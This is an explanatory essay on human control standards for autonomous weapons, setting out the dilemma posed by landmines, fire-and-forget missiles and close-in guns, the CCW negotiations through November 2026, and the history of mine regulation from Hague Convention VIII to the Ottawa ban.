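# Mines, Fire-and-Forget Missiles and Close-In Defence: The Problem They Pose for Human Control Standards

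## What a human control standard asks for, and which old weapons are at issue

A human control standard is any rule that makes the lawful or acceptable use of a weapon depend on the control a person has over it. Governments, lawyers and campaign groups have argued about such standards since around 2012, when progress in robotics and computing made it likely that armed forces would soon field weapons that could find and attack targets on their own. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, while campaigners call them killer robots.

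Weapons that strike without a human decision at the moment of attack have existed for much longer than that. A landmine explodes under whatever is heavy enough to set it off. Some missiles search for a target after launch, and automatic guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles before a sailor could take aim. These are legacy weapons, meaning that they had long been in wide use when the debate began, and most armed forces treat them as ordinary equipment. Anyone who drafts a rule on human control has to decide how to treat them.

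### Selecting and engaging a target

A soldier with a rifle sees an armed truck across a valley, judges that it belongs to the enemy, aims and pulls the trigger. A person has both picked the target and applied the force, seconds apart and with the truck in view.

A soldier buries an anti-vehicle mine under a road on Monday and arms it. On Thursday a truck drives over the spot, its weight presses down a plate, and the mine explodes. The soldier decided that a heavy vehicle on that stretch of road should be blown up, but nobody made a decision about this particular truck. The mine would explode even if the truck were carrying flour to a village.

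Under a common definition, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A mine meets this definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, uses a definition of this kind in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. To engage a target is to apply force to it. "Select" is a looser word, since a mine doesn't choose anything. Its sensor takes a reading, and the weapon strikes if the reading matches a pattern that people set beforehand, called the target profile. The profile can be as simple as a weight, or it can combine the heat, radar echo, speed and direction typical of one type of military vehicle.

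Activation is the last human act after which the weapon can strike by itself, such as arming a mine, launching a missile or switching a gun to automatic. The ICRC stresses that the user cannot determine in advance exactly what the weapon will then hit, or when or where. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence or even a computer. The ICRC counts mines and automatic close-in guns as autonomous weapons already in use, along with some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other respects, such as navigation. Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and several would exclude most legacy weapons.

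### Meaningful human control and the American alternative

The best-known human control standard is "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, called for it in a short paper on British policy in April 2013. Ministers had said that weapons would always stay under human control, and the group objected that they had not explained what such control consisted of.

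Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to rule out control in name only. An operator who presses a button each time a light comes on, without knowing what the light means, formally controls every shot, but Article 36 did not want that to count. The phrase "meaningful human control" left open how much more an operator needs to know, how much time they need, and how much power they need to stop the weapon. That vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, since governments that agreed on little else could endorse it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, still uses it, urging states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

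People read the demand for control in two ways. The strict reading requires a person to approve each target at the moment of attack, as the soldier with the rifle does. The loose reading requires only an earlier human decision to deploy the weapon, so the soldier who buried the mine also satisfies it, though he fails the strict one.

The United States had already chosen different wording in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is internal policy and binds nobody outside the department. It uses "judgment" where Article 36 would write "control", and the difference matters in practice. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles has exercised judgment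 about using force, even though nobody on board controls which missile the gun targets first. The word "appropriate" allows further flexibility, and American officials have argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and every situation.

Even governments that want no new law accept human control in some form. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate calls human control an important element in complying with the law of war. The delegate adds that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia and Article 36 can therefore both speak of human control and still disagree about nearly every weapon it might apply to.

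### The three duties of an attacker

Both phrases draw on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which is much older than they are. It binds those who plan, order or carry out an attack, whatever weapon they use. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify a target and by calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

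The ICRC holds that these duties require human judgement about a particular situation, and that nobody can hand that judgement to a machine. This is fairly simple for the soldier with the rifle, who has one truck and one shot to assess. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target will trigger the strike, and so has to assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, allowing for foreseeable changes during that time. The ICRC considers this possible only under tight constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

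Much therefore depends on predictability, meaning how well the user can foresee what the weapon will do, and to what, in the conditions of use. Predictability differs from reliability, which is how consistently the weapon performs as designed. A mine that explodes every time something heavy rolls over it is perfectly reliable, but its effects are unpredictable on a road that carries both army trucks and buses, because the person who laid it cannot know which will come first.

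The kind of target also matters. A warship, tank or missile is a military objective by nature and remains one from one hour to the next. A house is a military objective only while someone uses it for military purposes, for example as a firing position, and a sensor that registers shape or heat cannot detect when that use ends. The ICRC regards such objects as poorly suited to generalised target profiles, and people as more difficult still, because a fighter who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once.

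### Three families of legacy weapons

Mines are the oldest of the weapons at issue. After soldiers or sailors lay and arm a mine, it explodes when a person, vehicle or ship sets off its sensor, perhaps years later. Most states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans mines set off by a person, but mines against vehicles and ships remain in many arsenals.

A fire-and-forget missile guides itself to a target after launch with no further input from the operator. Many follow an object the operator chose before firing, and the ICRC does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a pre-defined target. Others have a lock-on-after-launch mode, in which the missile's sensor first finds the target during flight.

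Close-in weapon systems, best known from warships, are short-range automatic guns or missile mounts that shoot down incoming missiles, shells or aircraft. In automatic mode, the system detects, tracks and fires on targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop the engagement.

Until recently, these weapons, apart from anti-personnel mines, caused little alarm among people who worry about autonomy, partly because of how armed forces use them. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, and mostly in places where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons do not move, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Such limits on target types, area, duration, number of strikes and setting can be called bounded use. Mines fit this description least well, since they usually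 lie unattended. The ICRC also warns that militaries have begun to loosen the limits on where, and against what, they use autonomous weapons, so their use in past decades may not reliably predict their use in the next.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. It has 128 parties, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks back to three informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Both the group and the treaty's conferences work by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

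In 2023 the parties gave the GGE three years to agree on a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", meaning that delegates would settle what it should contain but not whether it would be a treaty. After 30 days of formal meetings, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting the following week that the report includes a characterisation of the weapons at issue, a confirmation that IHL applies to them, measures to reduce risk, provisions on responsibility, and a requirement of control and human judgment, according to the United Nations transcript.

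That last pairing puts the campaigners' noun beside the American one, and the chair's summary omits "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion alongside the group's final session whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports a related criticism from the ICRC that the group had confirmed general principles of IHL without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict.

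The elements then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of a US working paper, the United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the GGE to negotiate a new protocol and present a draft in 2027. Most states favoured a treaty. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority suffices, had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

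The conference required consensus, so the number of states in favour was not enough to secure a negotiating mandate. The talks ran overnight and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes the failure to Russian objections. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that names the United States among the opponents.

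Some countries would not accept the verb "negotiate", the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), so the mandate that passed uses "elaborate". The Associated Press also reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the conference's final document, the GGE is to produce, by consensus, an instrument setting out how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. The mandate does not prejudge the nature of the instrument. The group must also recommend what legal form it should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, and report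 in 2028.

The September elements thus have the conference's endorsement but no legal force of their own. The GGE will start turning them into a full text on 1 March 2027. Thöni expects the work to separate weapons that IHL forbids from weapons that states may keep under regulation. The GGE will need to place mines, self-guiding missiles and close-in guns in one of these groups or give a reason for leaving them out.

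## The objection set out as an argument

The GGE will find these weapons hard to place because of an objection that critics of human control standards have pressed since 2014. Written out in full, it is a dilemma with five premises:

1. A human control standard either requires a person to approve each target at the moment of attack, or it does not.
2. If it does, it condemns mines, missiles that find their own targets, and close-in guns in automatic mode.
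3. Those weapons are acceptable, so a standard that condemns them is wrong.
4. If it does not, a single human decision to deploy the weapon is enough.
5. Somebody decides to deploy every weapon, so any future weapon would pass too.

Every human control standard is therefore either wrong or empty. An empty standard would add nothing to IHL, but it would not make an unlawful attack lawful, because IHL would still apply.

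The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five premises must accept the conclusion. A defender of control standards therefore has to find a false premise. The first premise can't be false, because any rule either requires something or doesn't, and the claim about what a strict standard condemns follows from how the weapons work. The two premises open to serious doubt are that legacy weapons are acceptable and that any standard short of the strict one requires only a decision to deploy.

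### Who makes the objection

Opposing camps supplied the two halves of the dilemma. The half about strict standards began as a complaint about one text. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts unconnected to the ICRC, gave diplomats in Geneva a list of "minimum necessary standards" for meaningful human control. Under these standards, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. Somebody must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely side effects, and there must be a way to call the attack off quickly.

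Two months later Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, replied in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that these conditions, strictly interpreted, would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He found it hard to take seriously a minimum standard that so many uncontroversial weapons failed to meet. He suggested starting from existing weapons and asking how autonomous ones differ.

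*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) points out that catapult crews never had a perfect view of the target area and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. It argues that a definition of human control that rules out weapons now in uncontroversial use, some of which make civilian casualties less likely, is "not practical or likely to be adopted".

This criticism fits ICRAC's list much better than it fits Article 36's standard, which made the phrase famous. Horowitz and Scharre report that in 2013 Article 36 asked for adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result. It accepted that one attack might include several targets, but held that control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed timely consideration. The best-known human control standard was therefore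 never strict in the sense the dilemma requires.

The half of the objection about loose standards comes more from campaigners. Mark Gubrud, a member of ICRAC, objected to how the American directive classes missiles that lock on after launch. It treats them as semi-autonomous as long as military procedures make it likely that they will meet only targets an operator has selected. The directive does not limit how sophisticated the missiles' sensors and software may become, and Gubrud called this "a loophole The Terminator could walk through". Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, quotes the remark and similarly argues that every autonomous weapon will operate under some constraints that people set beforehand, so such constraints cannot by themselves show that a person selected the target.

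A year later Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagined three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X wants an informed person to approve every action of the weapon. State Y requires only that an operator can watch and veto, while State Z thinks the original programming is control enough. Crootof cites a report that an American delegate implied something similar to State Z's view at the 2014 talks.

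### Standards between the two extremes

State Y's standard is a problem for the dilemma because it requires more than a decision to deploy but doesn't require a person to approve each target. A supervised close-in gun meets the standard, while a mine or a missile that nobody can recall does not. A rule can drop one requirement and keep others, so not every standard weaker than the strict reading amounts to the loosest one.

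Horowitz and Scharre themselves propose a standard in this middle ground. They start from how people control weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. A bomber pilot may strike a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders approved beforehand. At least 30 countries have automatic defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft. People control these by setting the rules of engagement, choosing when to switch the system on, and watching it so they can switch it off.

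From these cases they draw three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

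A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what sets it off, or what else is in the area, fails this test despite deciding to deploy it. A pilot who fires a missile that cannot be recalled can pass if the pilot understands how it will behave. The proposal therefore avoids the dilemma as stated. Crootof expects states to keep disagreeing, but about what counts as an "informed" decision, "sufficient" information or "proper" training.

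Horowitz and Scharre build on a survey of current practice that omits mines. The person who arms a mine usually knows less about the eventual strike than the user of any weapon they discuss. Either that person's information is insufficient, and a legacy weapon fails the standard after all, or "sufficient" must be interpreted very broadly.

### Why a single threshold cannot sort the weapons

A critic can repair the dilemma by replacing the claim about a single decision to deploy with the more careful claim that any standard loose enough to admit the legacy weapons will also admit the future weapons that worry people. This version is harder to answer, but it depends on two assumptions that the critic seldom states: that control is one quantity with one threshold, and that the same threshold applies to every weapon.

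Roff and Moyes (2016) leave open how far a person may be, in distance or time, from the act they supposedly control. If the quantity is time, a standard might set a maximum delay between the last human decision and the strike. Another standard might ignore time and limit what the weapon could strike. The table applies both ideas to four cases, using invented figures.

| Weapon | Longest delay after the last human decision | What it could strike |
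|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun left in automatic mode | 6 hours | Objects flying at the ship at missile speed |
| Missile sent to search for tanks | 5 minutes | Any tank in the search area |
| Mine that reacts only to tanks | 10 years | Any tank that drives over it |
| Drone that attacks anyone in a town carrying a long metal object | 10 minutes | Soldiers, plumbers, farmers |

Suppose negotiators want to permit the gun and the missile but forbid the mine and the drone. A limit on delay alone cannot do this, because any limit long enough to permit the gun's six hours also permits the drone, which strikes within ten minutes. A limit on range alone also fails, because the missile and the mine react to exactly the same thing, so any limit that permits one permits the other.

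The two limits together separate these cases, although the critic was right that no single threshold does. If a weapon may strike only military objectives by nature, and only within a day of the last human decision, the gun and the missile pass. The drone fails because its range of targets is too wide, and the mine fails because it can strike more than a day after that decision.

Describing autonomy as a matter of degree would not have helped. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports general agreement that autonomy is a spectrum rather than an on-off property, but drawing a line across that spectrum still sets a single threshold.

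The limits also don't have to be the same for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) suggest "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its task, and the "then" part sets the mix of human and machine control the law would require for that use. Such a rule could allow a longer delay as the range of possible targets narrows. The ship's gun might be allowed a delay of several hours, while the drone's operator would have to approve every strike.

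Other writers choose different variables. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, proposes a test of time, geography and discernment. Cook considers meaningful human control useless and possibly harmful as a standard until someone defines what it means in practice. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* ties the amount of control to uncertainty about the target and would, for now, bar autonomous weapons from encounters with moving, unidentified objects.

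With enough extra variables, however, a drafter can fit a rule to any list of favoured weapons, and a critic may fairly suspect that the drafter chose the variables for that purpose. The two limits in the table can be justified by reasons that do not depend on wanting the gun to pass. A narrow range of targets serves the duty of distinction. A short delay matters because facts change, and ten years after a mine is laid, the tank that crosses it may belong to a peacekeeping force. The exact cut-off of one day is still a matter of judgement.

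Complicated rules are also harder to apply. Crootof observes that engineers rate a robot's autonomy on several scales, such as how often it needs contact with an operator and how well it copes with uncertainty. She thinks this is too complicated for a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and prefers to ask whether the weapon can use force against a specific target without a human acting first. Her test works well for deciding which weapons belong in the discussion, but it cannot determine how much control each one needs.

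### What long acceptance proves

The remaining doubtful premise is that legacy weapons are acceptable. Critics usually support it by pointing to decades of use without much protest. Crootof offers the fullest argument of this kind. She argued in 2015 that armed forces already had many autonomous weapons, when nearly everyone on both sides of the debate believed that none existed yet. Her examples included the American Phalanx gun on warships, the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and destroys them, and sea mines that release a torpedo when a ship passes. She classes an ordinary landmine as merely automated, because it reacts to a trigger without processing information. She concluded that autonomous weapons could not be unlawful as a class, because states were already using these ones lawfully and with little criticism.

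One lawful example is enough to establish that conclusion. The Harpy detects only radars and the Phalanx attacks only missiles and aircraft, so neither has to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The argument depends on what these weapons strike, and their long service adds little to it. It shows only that some autonomous weapons can be lawful, not that each legacy weapon is acceptable in each of its uses.

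The lack of protest is weaker evidence than it looks. If almost everyone thought autonomous weapons were still in the future, few people can have judged existing weapons by the standards they had in mind for autonomous ones. Outsiders also often lack the facts. Crootof notes that reports conflicted over the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun for the border with North Korea, and that observers struggle to tell how autonomous any given system is.

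Armed forces may keep a weapon for decades because it has done little harm, because it is useful, or because they are used to it. Only a record of low harm supports the claim that the weapon is acceptable, and only for the conditions in which it has been used. A gun that has endangered few civilians on the open sea might endanger many beside a busy airport. Armed forces can also keep a weapon after serious failures. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Scharre names people's incomplete understanding of the system as a major factor, yet the Patriot is still in service.

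States often accept weapons because they are useful. Crootof quotes M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 that the more effective a weapon is, the less states tend to restrict it. The Hague peace conferences had condemned expanding bullets and the dropping of explosives from balloons, which Royse thought inefficient or useless, but kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. Crootof finds that later practice partly supports this view, with chemical weapons as a clear exception and anti-personnel mines as a possible one. To the extent that Royse was right, a weapon's long use mainly shows that soldiers found it useful.

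Armed forces do sometimes discard weapons that they cannot direct well. Scharre describes a version of the American Tomahawk missile that entered service in the 1980s to search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s. Officers have said, in accounts that Scharre calls anecdotal, that nobody properly understood how to use it. Without good information on where the Soviet ships were, they did not know where to fire. The weapons still in service have therefore been through a kind of selection, but mostly for military value. Harm to civilians would have counted only where it also hindered the mission.

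Law can change habit. Armies treated anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment for most of the twentieth century, until the 1997 treaty. According to Crootof, observers largely credit that treaty with the growing stigma against the weapon. She adds that military manuals now tend to explain the ban on biological weapons by saying the weapons are indiscriminate, rather than by citing the treaty that forbids them. If attitudes partly follow the law, current attitudes cannot settle what future law should be.

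A defender of control standards can therefore accept that some old weapons fail them. Long use with little harm is still a reason to be cautious about condemning a weapon, and a rule that prohibited a ship's last defence against missiles would need a very good justification. There is no comparable case for protecting a mine that lies unattended under a public road for years, however long armies have used such mines.

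Crootof's 2016 paper offers a better way than acceptance to decide which weapons to protect. She proposes that distinction, proportionality and precaution should act as a "floor" under any interpretation of meaningful human control. Her example is a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a pilot on board. The bomber may offer more human control, but the munition is often more accurate and needs less explosive force, so requiring the commander to send the bomber could kill more civilians. Crootof would reject any definition that puts control first when doing so increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

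The floor gives a reason to allow the ship's gun that doesn't rely on tradition, since forbidding automatic mode would endanger the crew and rarely protect any civilian. It gives a weaker reason to allow the mine under the road. Crootof's mention of soldiers goes further than the three duties, which mainly protect civilians. Almost any limit on weapons puts some soldiers at greater risk, so if that risk alone were enough to reject a control standard, hardly any standard would be acceptable.

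### Replies open to each side

Besides setting several limits and giving up some old weapons, defenders can change what the rule applies to. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, describes the law that states might adopt as a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, not as a ban on a category of weapons. Under the strict half of the dilemma, the rule would then prohibit certain uses of a weapon rather than the weapon itself. A ship's gun might meet the standard when an operator authorises each engagement but fail it in a fully automatic mode. This change helps little with mines, because they operate only automatically.

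The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* mentions two other ways to avoid the problem: exempting defensive systems, or counting control exercised in a "wider loop", such as by the person who defines the targeting criteria. Either would spare many legacy weapons, though an exemption could lead to disputes over which systems count as defensive. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told the British Parliament that disagreement in Geneva over the meaning of "autonomy" often displaces the question of why a weapon should be permitted or prohibited.

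The critic also has good replies, one of which is to treat the objection as a forecast. Horowitz and Scharre say that states are unlikely to adopt a definition that outlaws uncontroversial weapons, and they may be right even if some of those weapons ought to be banned. Crootof likewise expects states to keep weapons that do what no other weapon can. Such a forecast matters in a forum that works by consensus, although it does not settle what negotiators should want.

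The critic can also ask what the limits in the table have to do with human control, since a weapon could satisfy both with nobody watching it. Defenders can answer that such limits let the person who activates the weapon foresee its strikes, and that this person's decision covers only the strikes they could foresee. The critic will then say that IHL already requires this foresight, so the standard is redundant.

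How serious this redundancy is depends on what the standard is for, and Horowitz and Scharre find two schools of thought. The first treats meaningful human control as a principle of design and use that helps armed forces comply with existing law. Redundancy matters little here, since a rule that spells out what compliance takes can be useful even if it adds no new duty. The second treats control as a separate requirement, so a weapon could satisfy every existing rule of IHL and still be illegal. Its members have to explain what is wrong with such a weapon, and their hardest case would be an automatic gun that has defended ships for decades without harming a civilian.

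## Mines: the victim triggers the weapon, long after the last human decision

An automatic gun with a clean record is a hard case for defenders of control standards, but mines are a problem for the critics. The critics' argument depends on legacy weapons being acceptable, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Mines also leave the longest gap between the last human act and the strike, so they are a harder test of the loose reading than other legacy weapons.

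### From emplacement to explosion

A landmine is an explosive charge with a fuze, the part that senses a target and starts the explosion. A soldier who buries a mine in a road by hand knows exactly where it lies and can see who uses the road that day. When artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter mines over a wide area, the crew knows only roughly where they came down. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW agreement on landmines as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), sets different recording rules for the two methods. Armed forces must map a hand-laid minefield against at least two reference points and, where feasible, record the position of each mine. For scattered mines, estimated coordinates are enough, normally those of the area's corners.

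The next step is arming, which activates the mine. The soldier pulls out a safety pin or turns a switch, and many fuzes then wait some minutes before going live so that the soldier can leave. Scattered mines arm themselves after landing. When the mine is armed, the soldier knows what will set it off and what the road looks like that day, but can only guess what the road will look like a month later.

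The mine then does nothing until something triggers its sensor. Most mines use one or more of four kinds. A pressure fuze reacts to weight. Many anti-personnel mines explode under 10 or 15 kilograms, about the weight of a small child. Anti-vehicle mines usually need more than 100 kilograms, so a person can usually walk over one without setting it off, but a farmer driving a tractor can detonate it. A magnetic sensor detects how a large piece of steel distorts the earth's magnetic field. Acoustic sensors pick up the noise of an engine or propeller, and seismic sensors pick up vibrations in the ground, such as footsteps. Designers often combine them, so that a seismic sensor that draws little power switches on a magnetic one, which confirms that a vehicle is overhead. The soldier may know all these settings, but they describe only physical properties, which don't show whether the person or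 vehicle is a lawful target.

When a reading matches the target profile, the fuze sets off a detonator, which sets off the main charge. This takes a fraction of a second, so nobody has a chance to call off the strike. By then the soldier who laid the mine may be asleep, in another country or dead, and may never learn that it exploded.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, the last moment when a person can judge whether the strike is lawful. Amended Protocol II supports this view by defining indiscriminate use as a kind of "placement", such as placing a mine where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A soldier who lays a mine on Monday is therefore already responsible for harm to a truck that comes on Thursday, and cannot plead ignorance of the truck. However, this view still allows the human judgement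 to come long before the strike.

### Sea mines with better sensors

The oldest common sea mine is a floating ball of explosive on a cable, with soft metal horns. When a ship's hull bends a horn, it breaks a glass tube of acid inside. The acid activates a small battery, and the current fires the mine. Any ship's hull can trigger it. The crew laying the mine can choose among targets only by setting its depth, so that fishing boats pass over it and ships with a deeper draught hit it.

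Influence mines lie on the seabed or are held by a cable. They detect a passing ship by its magnetic field, sound or water pressure, so they can explode without contact. Modern ones compare these readings with stored patterns, called signatures, and can ignore vessels that are too small or whose sound doesn't match. Some also let a set number of ships pass before they explode, so a channel may still be dangerous after several ships have crossed it safely. The crew laying such a mine can specify the kind of ship it should hit but not the flag or cargo, and a large tanker may produce readings much like those of a naval supply ship.

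A third kind releases a torpedo. The American CAPTOR, which entered service around 1979, was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. It listened for submarines, did not respond to surface ships, and released the torpedo when it detected a submarine. The torpedo then homed in on the submarine by itself, so the explosion could happen well away from where the crew had laid the mine.

Of the three mines, CAPTOR probably best satisfies the duty of distinction, although it would rank worst on a standard based on how much the machine does. It targets submarines, nearly all of which are warships and therefore military objectives by nature. The contact mine, which does almost nothing by itself, is the most likely to sink a ferry. CAPTOR could still attack a submarine belonging to a neutral state, or to an enemy that had recently made peace.

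### A control rule from 1907

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant and fishing vessels after the fighting had ended. Governments responded at The Hague in 1907 with Convention VIII, on "automatic submarine contact mines". In the U.S. State Department's published text, Article 1 forbids unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them "ceases to control them".

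The drafters tied the lawfulness of a weapon to a person's control over it more than a century before Article 36 did. They did not define control, but they probably meant staying close enough to watch the mines and to warn ships or recover the mines if necessary. They cannot have meant approving each target, since nobody chooses which ship bumps into a drifting mine. Anchored mines could stay active for longer, but had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Torpedoes had to become harmless once they had missed. In each case the weapon had to stop working at about the time its user no longer knew where it was.

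Other parts of the convention are much weaker. States had to do "their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stopped watching the mines, they had to announce the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs allowed. They could not lay mines off an enemy coast with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping, but they could avoid this ban by claiming a second object. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

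The convention also applies only if every state fighting in a war has joined it, so according to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war. It covers only contact mines, which leaves out modern influence mines. The study nonetheless concludes that the convention has shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. The convention is weak evidence that control rules work. It does show that governments found it natural to regulate a legacy weapon by asking what happens once its user loses control, and that they could do so without requiring a human decision for each strike.

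### Fences and timers

Amended Protocol II does something similar on land. It lets armed forces lay anti-personnel mines inside a marked and fenced area, provided that military personnel monitor it to keep civilians out and the mines are cleared before the forces leave. Otherwise, the mines must destroy themselves after a set time and have a backup, typically a battery that runs down, that disables them if self-destruction fails. This second option limits how long the mines stay active without requiring anyone to stay nearby. Scattered anti-personnel mines must always have both the self-destruct mechanism and the backup.

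Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. For 1,000 scattered anti-personnel mines that all arm properly, the limits work out as follows.

| Time since the mines landed | Most that may remain unexploded | Most that may still work as mines |
|---|---|---|
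| During the first 30 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Just after 30 days | 100 | 100 |
| After 120 days | 100 | 1 |

All 100 remaining mines may still work on day 31, because the annex sets no separate limit on working mines until day 120. If none explodes late, the backup must have disabled 99 of them by day 120. The timer may fail in 10% of cases and the backup in 1% of those, which allows one working mine in a thousand (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). The 99 disabled mines stay in the ground with the working one, and a farmer who finds any of the 100 has to assume that it works.

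These are standards for design and construction, so a mine can meet them and still perform worse in mud or frost. According to The Washington Times (2020), Pentagon officials put the chance that a U.S. anti-personnel mine stays active after its set period at 6 in a million. That is about 167 times lower than the protocol's limit, if the two figures refer to comparable periods.

The protocol has larger gaps than the failure rates it allows. A force that loses a minefield to an enemy advance no longer has to fence or monitor it, although the side that captures the ground must do so as far as feasible. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a timer and backup only "to the extent feasible". Anti-vehicle mines that soldiers lay by hand need neither, though the general duties to take precautions, keep records and clear mines after the fighting still apply. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines.

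Even a perfect timer only limits how long a mine can hurt people. For the first 30 days, the mine will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. The ICRC holds that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. By its account, an overwhelming majority of states decided that this whole approach was insufficient for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they moved from restricting them to banning them.

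### The ban and the operator's exception

The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its parties ever to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. According to the treaty text quoted by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, these are mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition depends on who sets off the explosion. A fragmentation charge connected to a tripwire across a path is a banned mine, but the treaty does not forbid the same charge if a soldier watches the path and fires it by hand.

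The Ottawa Convention therefore comes close to the strict reading for weapons that people would otherwise trigger with their own bodies, because it requires somebody on the attacker's side to fire them. Most of the world's states accepted that rule and gave up an ordinary weapon to comply with it. The Convention still allows anti-vehicle mines that the victim's vehicle sets off.

States seem to have banned mines because of the injuries they caused, with little thought about human control. The preamble, which appears in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, cites mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", most of them civilians. The ban still separates lawful from unlawful munitions by whether a person fires them. Its history suggests that governments can deal with bad weapons one at a time, but that approach means waiting until people have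 been injured.

### Spider: an old weapon with a new trigger

The United States never joined the treaty, but in the 2000s its army developed Spider, a replacement for older anti-personnel mines designed to keep a person in the firing decision. Each unit throws out tripwires and holds six small grenade launchers, which together cover a full circle. When somebody touches a wire, the unit sends a radio signal to an operator some distance away, who decides whether to fire. The operator can also switch the unit off to let friendly troops through, and soldiers can collect it and use it again.

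Spider's early design had a setting, the "battlefield override", that would have let the tripwire fire the grenades without the operator. With that setting on, Spider would have been a victim-triggered mine of the kind the Ottawa Convention bans. The army later removed the setting. One software function could therefore have determined whether the convention banned the same hardware, and an outside observer would have found it hard to tell which version was in the field.

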